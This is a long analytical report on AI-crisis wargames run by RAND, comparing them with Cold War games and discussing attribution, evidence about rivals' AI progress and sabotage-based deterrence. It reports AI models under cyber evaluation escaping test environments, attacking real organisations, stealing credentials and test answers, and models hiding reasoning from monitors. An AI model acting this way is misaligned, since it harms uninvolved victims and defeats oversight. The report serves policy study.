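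A missing Red team matters most when a crisis depends on two sides interpreting each other's actions, so the scripted second turn does less harm here than in a confrontation between governments. Many criminals were using the model, and no single opponent was trying to interpret the cabinet's signals. A foreign company's decision to release a model might also have nothing to do with what the cabinet had just decided.

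The exercises also gave the players a conflict of interest with no obvious counterpart in the Cold War games. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product and damaging a company it regarded as a strategic asset. The cabinet couldn't assess the risks of a model its own state had paid for, so it had to rely on the developer, which had reasons to play them down. In an American game of the 1960s, Blue had a fact book that described its own forces.

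Participants spent much of the discussion deciding whether the attacks were a national crisis or just a worse version of an everyday problem. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response. This may help less than they hope, because the NATO allies in Schelling's game had agreed on the stages of the crisis and still argued over which one they had reached. Unless the trigger is something officials can count, such as the number of hospitals offline, a future cabinet could have the same argument about whether events had met it.

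Participants also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. A single cabinet can debate that question, but no allies were in the session to respond. RAND has now run the same scenario with three neighbouring governments, so an obvious next exercise would put all three in separate rooms at the same time and let each find out what the others are willing to share.

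## Judging a rival's hidden progress in the Two Moonshots exercise

The European cabinets in RAND's FlowGPT exercises had to rely on a developer to tell them what its model could do. American players in Two Moonshots had to advise the president on a race to AGI without knowing how far anyone had got. They had to rely on an American company in the same way, and China's progress was even harder to judge.

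### Six groups and two claims

RAND ran the scenario six times in its usual Day After AGI format. In the first turn, players read American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion crash programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said its system had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

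Girven writes that China "announces" its programme to build AGI within a year, but in the after-action report by Predd and colleagues, players learn of it from American intelligence. Players should take the deadline more seriously if it was set in secret, because a government might announce an impossible deadline to impress its rivals but has less reason to set one privately. Still, a secret decision shows only what China's leaders want, and their engineers may not be able to deliver it.

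There was also some reason to doubt the premise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes AGI as moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but not, so far, as the guiding aim for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. The American company's claim also needed checking, because a firm that wants government support has a motive to exaggerate.

The players' advice depended heavily on what they thought would happen after somebody built AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead recommended more aggressive responses that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this lead also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

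Players also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who imagines a system that can do most office work may expect years of gradual change, while someone who imagines one that can also do AI research and build its own successor might see a few months' delay as fatal.

Players given the same briefing also made opposing recommendations depending on their attitudes to safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

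Players often agreed on more practical steps, such as investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures may have appealed because they seemed useful whether or not the claims were true. But Chinese intelligence would probably notice some of them and could take them as proof that Washington had started a crash programme of its own. Nobody played China, so the groups didn't learn how it would interpret these steps.

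### Would the first mover keep its lead?

Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. That is reasonable, but it's hard to see how an agency could do it with much confidence, because no country has ever had such an advantage to study.

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country would still have to use AGI for particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and that might sometimes be unworkable. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up.

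In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, instead of trying to win the race. The proposal is attractive because a president could adopt it without first guessing how long a lead would last. But it's unlikely to persuade someone who is sure the lead would be permanent, because that person sees losing the race as the disaster to avoid.

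In the six sessions, belief that the first mover would gain a permanent lead went together with aggressive advice, but this doesn't show that the belief came first. Players who already wanted to confront China may have found a permanent lead easier to believe in. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect rivals to catch up within months and the other half that experts expect them never to catch up.

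### What the Cold War players could look up

Players in the Cold War games had much better information about the other side's strength. In RAND's European exercises, the organisers prepared reference data and display maps of NATO and Soviet forces. Averch and Lavin report that two retired officers also served as consultants during the North Flank game. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* contains a fact book and background information for the Vietnam game. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* records that the organisers of that later game in the series published the fact book before play began.

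Players in the Cold War games mostly argued about their rival's intentions. Two Moonshots nearly reversed this, because players learned from intelligence reports what China wanted but had to guess what it could do.

Uncertainty in the Cold War games was easier to plan for in one respect. If Blue misjudged Red's determination, it still had some idea of the worst that Red's army could do. Players in Two Moonshots had no fact book entry for a Chinese AGI, so they had to imagine the worst case themselves.

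### What a photograph is worth

Suppose Blue's analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that Red's army can invade within a month and a 10 percent chance that Red will have AGI within a year. A satellite then photographs a mobilised division near the border and a large new data centre further inland. How much should each photograph change their estimates?

The answer depends on how often they would see the same thing if their suspicion were wrong. The table uses invented numbers and imagines 1,000 situations of each kind:

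| | Mobilised division | New data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the suspicion is true | 100 | 100 |
| Analysts see the evidence in | 90 of these | 90 of these |
| Situations in which the suspicion is false | 900 | 900 |
| Analysts see the evidence in | 90 of these | 675 of these |
| Chance that the suspicion is true, given the evidence | 90 of 180, or 50% | 90 of 765, or about 12% |

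The photographs are equally clear, but the one of the division raises the estimated chance that the rival is ready to invade from 10 to 50 percent, while the one of the data centre barely changes the estimated chance that it is close to AGI. Countries rarely call up thousands of reservists and keep them in the field unless they are ready to invade, but a country nowhere near AGI may well build data centres for banks, video services and ordinary AI products.

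This applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by a likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. It is 9 for the division (90% ÷ 10%) and only 1.2 for the data centre (90% ÷ 75%). The starting odds are 1 to 9, so the division makes them even and the data centre makes them 1.2 to 9.

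Weak evidence also leaves people disagreeing about as much as before. After seeing the data centre, a player who started at 5 percent should move to about 6 percent, and one at 40 percent should move to about 44 percent. This may partly explain why advice in Two Moonshots depended so much on what players already believed. More photographs of the same site don't help much. The power lines, cooling equipment and chip deliveries all come with the data centre, so analysts who count each one as separate evidence will become far too confident.

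None of this reveals what Red intends to do. Even if Blue were certain the division was ready to invade, Red could still be bluffing.

### The bomber gap, the missile gap and what satellites can see

One objection is that real governments in the Cold War had no fact books and often badly misjudged the other side's strength. In the mid-1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range bombers than it did. A few years later, they feared that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. On 21 September 1961, between Schelling's two Berlin games, a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. An up-to-date fact book for the second game would have been quite different from one for the first.

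The Cold War organisers gave their players more certainty than presidents had, so part of the contrast with Two Moonshots comes from the design of the games rather than the periods of history. Results from the Cold War games may not even apply to a real Cold War crisis in which one side had overestimated the other.

But satellite photographs would reveal less about China's AI progress than they did about Soviet missiles. Photographs did much to correct the missile gap estimate because analysts were worried about missiles on launchers, and they could count launchers. If analysts had photographs of every data centre in China, they would know how much computing hardware China might have, but they would still have to work out how good its models were.

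AI projects leave visible traces. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and spending $200 billion would be difficult to hide. The invented numbers also assume an ordinary data centre. If this one were on a military base, had its own power station and served no customers, analysts might expect to see a data centre like it in only 20 percent of the cases where Red was far from AGI. The likelihood ratio would then be 4.5, and the estimate would rise from 10 to 33 percent.

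Visible inputs may be even more useful for ruling a programme out. With the table's numbers, failing to find a large data centre lowers the chance of imminent AGI from 10 percent to about 4 percent, a bigger proportional change than finding one produces. This inference holds only if AGI requires a large data centre and the analysts have looked carefully.

Chinese developers have already shown that hardware can be a poor guide to a rival's progress. Anthropic, an American AI company, argues that export controls have been very successful in limiting China's supply of chips, but says Chinese laboratories have still built models close to American ones. It attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and favours tighter controls, so it has an interest in this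 explanation. But if the explanation is even partly right, an analyst who only counted chips would have underestimated China.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Outsiders can learn more about a developer's progress by testing its models, provided the developer releases them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal because the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. If the companies do that, a foreign government testing their public products will be measuring old technology.

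Companies sometimes disclose what they are holding back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an internal model, which Anthropic had discussed in its own risk report, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, the company's top model at the time. A company might be less forthcoming during an international crisis, and so might a state programme.

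A developer can also show that it has a powerful model without letting anybody use it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Such a proof is much better evidence than a data centre, because a laboratory with a weak model would almost never produce one. The company in Two Moonshots could similarly back up its claim by solving hard problems that government experts had chosen.

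Such a demonstration shows that a model can do mathematics, but not whether it can run a cyber campaign or design a weapon. A government that wants to hide its progress can also keep the proof secret, so the absence of a demonstration is weak evidence that a rival is behind.

Even inspectors with full access might struggle to judge what a model can do. According to Mills, researchers say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead human monitors about it. A developer could therefore describe its model honestly and still be wrong about its capabilities. The bomber gap had no equivalent problem, since observing a bomber did not change how it performed.

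CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Tracking performance is harder but probably matters more. Suppose a spy obtained an internal test result that would appear in 80 percent of cases where Red was close to AGI and in 5 percent of cases where it was not. That one result would raise the estimated probability that Red was close from 10 to 64 percent. A stolen copy of the model would be even better evidence.

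### Does uncertainty make people strike first?

A government that can't tell how far a rival has got might attack just in case. Neither Two Moonshots nor the Cold War games tested this by varying what players knew and keeping everything else the same. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes closest to such a test, with an experiment on cyber attacks and nuclear weapons that involved 580 players in 115 teams.

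Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had a territorial dispute with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the territory. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the session took about three hours. As in RAND's AI exercises, the exercise had no opposing team or Control.

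The organisers randomly gave the teams different information about the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Some teams learned that they had a cyber "exploit", a way to break into Other State's system and stop it from launching. Some learned that Other State had an exploit against theirs. Others were told both, or neither. The two briefings used nearly the same cautious language to explain that the attack would probably work, but that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

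| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams that had an exploit used them in the second. Teams that were vulnerable but had no exploit were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario. Uncertainty about a hidden weakness therefore did not by itself lead to nuclear pre-emption, and many players said it had made them more careful.

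The exploit seems to have caused more trouble because players trusted it too much. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. All but four plans relied on the cyber exploit, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although nothing in their briefing indicated that they had one.

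The nuclear result is based on few cases. If the organisers divided the teams about evenly, each condition had fewer than thirty teams, and the two percentages for nuclear use together represent roughly nine. The pattern would look less striking if three or four of those nine had decided differently. The evidence that players were eager to use the exploit is much stronger, because it comes from a large majority of the teams that had it.

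Vulnerability also led some teams that weren't planning to strike first to make an accidental nuclear war easier to start. They gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Other State attacked only the control system.

### How far this applies to AI

The experiment gives a reason not to assume that hidden AI progress will frighten governments into war. Facing a frightening technical threat that they couldn't measure made many players more cautious.

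However, one of their reasons for caution probably doesn't carry over to AI crises. Some vulnerable teams held back because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. One player explained, "we didn't think we'd be able to". A government worried about a rival's AI project wouldn't usually doubt its missiles or hackers, unless it thought the rival's AI could already disable them.

The threat in the experiment also wasn't growing. A government that believes its rival will soon gain a permanent lead has more to lose by waiting, which gives it an incentive to strike first that the vulnerable teams didn't have.

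Nuclear use is also an extreme step, and a government that would never take it out of uncertainty might still sabotage a data centre. The teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability are the best guide, because they had a hidden weakness and a way to respond without using nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, they used the exploit about half as often as the teams that had only an exploit, and some players said their own vulnerability had restrained them. In the second scenario, almost all of them used it, and many suggested that the vulnerability had pushed them to. One team wrote that it had to assume the enemy was already inside its system. Uncertainty about a rival's AI might similarly encourage caution early in a crisis and sabotage later, when war seems close.

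The players' overconfidence is the finding most likely to apply to AI. They had similar information about what each side could do to the other, but they tended to believe in their own capabilities and play down Other State's. A cabinet that believed the American company in Two Moonshots would be in much the same position as the teams with only an exploit. That belief could be more dangerous than the reports about China, because the cabinet would think it had a powerful advantage that nobody had tested in a conflict and that might not last.

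## Attacks of unknown origin in the Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise exercises

Players in Two Moonshots knew which country they were worried about, but players in Robot Insurgency, another exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series, had to advise the president on a deadly cyberattack without knowing who had carried it out. They saw China as either the enemy or an essential partner, depending on who was responsible.

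### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues break down each session's participants by rank:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
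| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, the players learned that somebody had attacked autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. The government was considering both military action against states that might be involved and a shutdown of digital systems in case AI agents were to blame.

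One week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They hadn't communicated with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

RAND's information-warfare exercise of the 1990s posed a simpler attribution problem. Molander and colleagues set the cyberattacks within a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia, so players had an obvious suspect.

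### Enemy or partner

The players would have considered an attack on Los Angeles by China an act of war, and they wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before it spread. It would be hard for a government to get China's close cooperation while mobilising against it.

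Suppose a cabinet has to choose between confronting China and working with it, and that confronting an innocent China would do three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one. If *p* is the probability that China is guilty, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*) from confrontation and *p* from cooperation. These are equal when *p* is 75 percent, so the cabinet should confront China only if it is more than 75 percent sure of China's guilt. A player who thinks both mistakes are equally bad would confront China at anything above 50 percent. If the evidence made China's guilt 60 percent likely, that player would advise confrontation and a player who accepted the three-to-one ratio would advise cooperation, despite agreeing about the evidence.

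A cabinet can also respond to an attack of unknown origin by waiting. In a set of cyber-crisis games whose report The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One player said they needed to "hurry up and wait". But in Robot Insurgency, players said that uncertainty about *further* attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A real cabinet would probably face both kinds of uncertainty at once. It might then act against whichever suspect it already distrusted most, although RAND didn't test this.

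Every group discussed who was responsible, as RAND's briefing had invited them to do. Their advice depended heavily on the answer, which is more informative. Several players in every session called for investment in faster attribution, even though one group consisted entirely of officials and another almost entirely of analysts. The organisers made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so the groups didn't respond to exactly the same crisis.

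### Responses that fit any attacker

The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

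These steps make sense, but a government could still regret them. Players in every session doubted that the United States could shut down such systems on a large scale, and didn't know which were most at risk. They also expected their emergency measures to have serious economic and social side effects.

Foreign governments might also misread these steps. In Proud Prophet, NATO needed four days to trace the attack on Bonn. After the attack, Blue took up defensive positions that Red may have mistaken for preparation to attack. Even if China had nothing to do with the Los Angeles attack, it might see the American military securing its command systems and conclude that Washington was about to blame it.

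### What the second turn made too easy

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to work with China and wished a back channel to Beijing already existed for this kind of emergency. Players in one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary channels might be useless. Even then, players worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this.

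The script gave the players proof after a week, and they didn't have to persuade China to accept it. It also protected them from the consequences of a wrong guess. In a game with a Chinese team, China might no longer have been willing to help a group that had recommended mobilising against it.

In *The Day After 2* (2026), which is about AI companies' own rehearsals for a catastrophic attack, the cyber-policy critic Sean Lawson raises a broader objection to exercises of this kind. Lawson argues that cyber policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and the news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

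This applies to part of Robot Insurgency. RAND's researchers deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI, while admitting it is unclear how this might happen. Two groups spent time on how the public would react. The exercise is not evidence that AI agents will kill people in Los Angeles. But the players had to deal with the attribution problem in the first turn, before they knew whether AI was responsible, so the finding about attribution doesn't depend on how the scenario ends.

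### Open moves and deniable ones

In Cyber Surprise, which Girven also names as part of the series, American players were closer to being the hidden attacker. According to a brief summary, they favoured acquiring or disrupting a Chinese AI model. Either would probably require a secret operation, and Chinese officials would then have to work out who had broken into their systems, the same question that the players in Robot Insurgency had badly wanted answered.

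Even a successful operation might not improve matters for long. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Snyder (2026) argues that disrupting cyber adversaries may harm them but is unlikely to bring long-term stability.

Most of the moves in the surviving accounts of the Cold War games were overt. Teams sent convoys, reinforced garrisons and bombed factories, and nobody doubted who had done it. The teams in RAND's European exercises always sent an explanation with their military moves. Both of RAND's 1950s games also allowed covert moves, but the main findings about signalling come from overt ones.

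For an attack to work as a signal, the other side has to get four things right:

1. It notices that something has happened.
2. It realises that somebody did it on purpose.
3. It works out who did it.
4. It understands what the attacker wants and where the attacker intends to stop.

Cold War players could usually take the first three for granted and still failed at the fourth, as Schelling's players did at Camp David. Software sabotage can fail as a signal at any of the four. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists difficulty in signalling intent as a typical feature of cyber conflict.

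Suppose Blue wants to warn Red to slow down its AI programme, so it secretly corrupts some of the data Red is using to train a model. The model performs worse than expected, but Red's engineers blame a faulty batch of data, replace it and carry on. Blue sees no change in Red's behaviour, concludes that Red has ignored the warning and takes more drastic action. RAND's Blue teams made a similar mistake when they decided too early that small steps had failed, but their opponents had noticed the steps.

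It is just as easy to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. If the cooling system in a Red data centre breaks down during a crisis, Red may think Blue attacked it. Red would learn very little from Blue's denial, because Blue would also deny a real attack.

A recent exercise suggests that these cases could be hard to tell apart. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which an AI agent played China against an American side. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move supplies for the American military. By the third move, it was targeting undefended AI software that forecast demand and scheduled cargo, corrupting the information people used to make decisions. When a supply forecast is wrong, people usually assume first that it is an ordinary error. The game is better evidence that such an attack is possible than that Chinese officers would choose it.

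Deniability can also help keep a crisis under control. If the public doesn't know about an attack, the victim's leaders are under less pressure to retaliate and can pretend that nothing happened. Secrecy helped Kennedy similarly when he gave up the missiles in Turkey. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace but not yet beyond it, which is some evidence that governments can tolerate many hidden attacks.

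But this works best if the victim's leaders know privately who attacked them and why. An attacker using sabotage as a deterrent threat could tell them by leaving a recognisable trace or sending a discreet message, though either would give the victim evidence to publish.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the Cold War games, a team under attack could nearly always assume that somebody had ordered the attack. Several incidents in 2026 show that this assumption is no longer safe.

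On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from beginning to end (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails off. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

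Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was an AI agent, but not which model it used. Its investigators might have found the source eventually, but OpenAI's announcement came first.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In all four, the evaluation instructions told Claude to break into a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

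The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company unknown to the model, which then used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data.

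Both victims could easily have believed that somebody had singled them out, if they had noticed. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had detected anything.

Even Anthropic had trouble explaining why its models had done this. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment problem, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September after a closer study, and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic revised its account within six weeks even though it had full records of the models' actions and written reasoning, while a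 foreign government would have had only the damage as evidence.

These incidents are much less alarming than the second turn of Robot Insurgency. The models were following instructions to carry out an attack, and they ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI agents will spread around the world with aims of their own, but strong evidence that an AI system can attack a real target nobody meant it to attack.

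A government may also be running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A foreign victim might have traced these actions to the British state, identifying the right country but misunderstanding what had happened.

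Finding that an AI agent carried out an attack doesn't rule out a hostile government either. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security firm Irregular, describes an earlier campaign against roughly 30 organisations in which an AI model ran most of the intrusion. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state had sponsored the campaign. Irregular also provided the test environments in which Claude later reached the internet. An investigator might find an AI agent at work in both cases, although only the first was state-sponsored.

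Players in Robot Insurgency asked for a new government capability for analysing AI systems, including a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The incidents of 2026 suggest that much of the evidence would be in the developers' records. An agreement that developers will search their records quickly after an unexplained attack may therefore help governments more than better tracing alone. The first search could still fail, as Anthropic's did.

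Suppose an American model under test damaged a Chinese city's power grid. Washington would say it was an accident, and it would say the same after a secret attack. Hugging Face's chief executive readily accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, but Beijing would have less reason to believe Washington. An independent investigation could help, but might take too long. METR, which Anthropic engaged to examine its incidents, has an initial agreement of eight weeks, while the players in Robot Insurgency had one week. The quickest way to convince Beijing might be to hand over the test records, but these could reveal how capable the model was and how to make it attack.

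## Whether an AI race has an equivalent of mutual vulnerability

If Beijing decided that the damage to its power grid was an attack, it would still have to consider American nuclear weapons before it hit back. Cold War players also had to consider nuclear retaliation. Fear of it was the most common reason for nuclear restraint in Pauly's 26 games, although teams in RAND's European exercises had escalated despite it.

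An AI race might remove this reason for restraint. In Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned that AGI might become so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists use "splendid" for a first strike that leaves the victim unable to respond. If the leader in AI had this ability, it could attack without fearing retaliation, and restraint in the Cold War games would be weak evidence of how it would behave.

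### When striking first pays

Suppose a government thinks its rival may be about to gain a decisive advantage. In the simplest case, striking first pays when

*p* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival, if left alone, will gain the advantage, and *L* is the loss the government would then suffer. *C* is the harm the strike itself does to the government, such as lost aircraft and angry allies. *r* is the chance that the rival retaliates, and *R* is the damage if it does. The formula assumes that the strike works.

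The numbers below are invented. Only the chance of retaliation differs between the columns.

| | Retaliation assured | Rival nearly disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from waiting (*p* × *L*) | 30% × 100 = 30 | 30% × 100 = 30 |
| Direct cost of the strike (*C*) | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of retaliation (*r* × *R*) | 90% × 200 = 180 | 5% × 200 = 10 |
| Total expected cost of striking | 185 | 15 |
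| Does striking first pay? | No | Yes |

With these numbers, a rival can deter the strike if its chance of retaliating is greater than 12.5 percent.

But even assured retaliation doesn't deter everyone. A leader might be 95 percent sure that the rival will gain the advantage and consider that outcome as bad as a nuclear war, assigning each a loss of 200. Waiting has an expected loss of 190, compared with 185 for striking. Mutual vulnerability restrains leaders only if they think a nuclear war would be clearly worse than losing the race.

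The country that is ahead in AI is more likely to face a disarmed rival, while a country that is behind would be attacking an opponent whose nuclear forces still work. This may help explain why *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly than from a state trying to prevent one.

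### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear arsenals will still exist during an AI race, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the country leading in AI could escape retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces before they were launched or by stopping nearly every weapon that was launched.

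To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the country leading in AI would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Hacking the rival's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so a physical attack would have to follow. A near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, and the rival could get around it by smuggling small nuclear weapons into the leading country's cities. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, as a sign that countries already look for ways around them.

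Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons, and AI gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so at least one weapon survives 87 percent of the time. A few surviving weapons would do less damage than the whole arsenal, perhaps 50 units instead of 200. The expected damage from retaliation is then about 43 units, more than the 30 that the attacker hopes to save. If the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance that any survive falls to 18 percent and the expected damage to 9 units, so the strike would be worthwhile. AI would have to be extremely reliable, and a government would have to trust that reliability without a full test.

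The calculation no longer holds if all 200 weapons depend on the same flawed command system, since a hacker might then disable them all at once. That makes the cyber version of the splendid first strike the most worrying one. Players may also trust it too much, as the teams with a cyber exploit did in the experiment by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for countries with large, well-protected arsenals. It doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that states might rush to protect their forces in dangerous ways. Leaders could also be wrong about what AI can do. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for deterrence than its actual progress. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might attack while it still has one.

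Nuclear weapons are also a poor deterrent against small attacks. Mueller expects that attacks on AI facilities below some level would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can know that level in advance. Suppose secret sabotage would cut the rival's chance of a decisive advantage from 30 to 20 percent, a gain of 10 on the invented scale. If the sabotage itself would lose the attacker 1, and there is a 20 percent chance of a limited reprisal that would lose it another 20, the total expected loss is 5. The sabotage is worthwhile even though both arsenals are intact.

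### Sabotage as a substitute for retaliation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this kind of attack in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War name for deterrence through mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), he and a colleague restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four main premises:

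- A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate its rivals. It might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence.
- Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use superintelligence peacefully.
- The likeliest route to such dominance is to hand AI research over to AI entirely. This could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, or leave nobody in control of the result.
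- Rivals can sabotage these projects, because they need enormous data centres and fragile chip supply chains, and most AI companies have weak security.

If these premises are true, a government that tries to achieve dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. Their methods range from secretly sabotaging a model's training to bombing a data centre. The hope is that this prospect will deter governments from trying.

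Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deterred attack with the threat of retaliation, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to deter racing with the threat of sabotage that would make the race pointless. Strategists call the first deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, racing costs 10, and the chance of success is 50 percent. Racing is then worth 50 − 10 = 40. If sabotage cuts the chance of success to 5 percent, racing is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and a sensible government stays out. If sabotage cuts the chance only to 40 percent, racing is still worth 30.

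### Would the threat stop anyone?

David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage would delay a rival without stopping it. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

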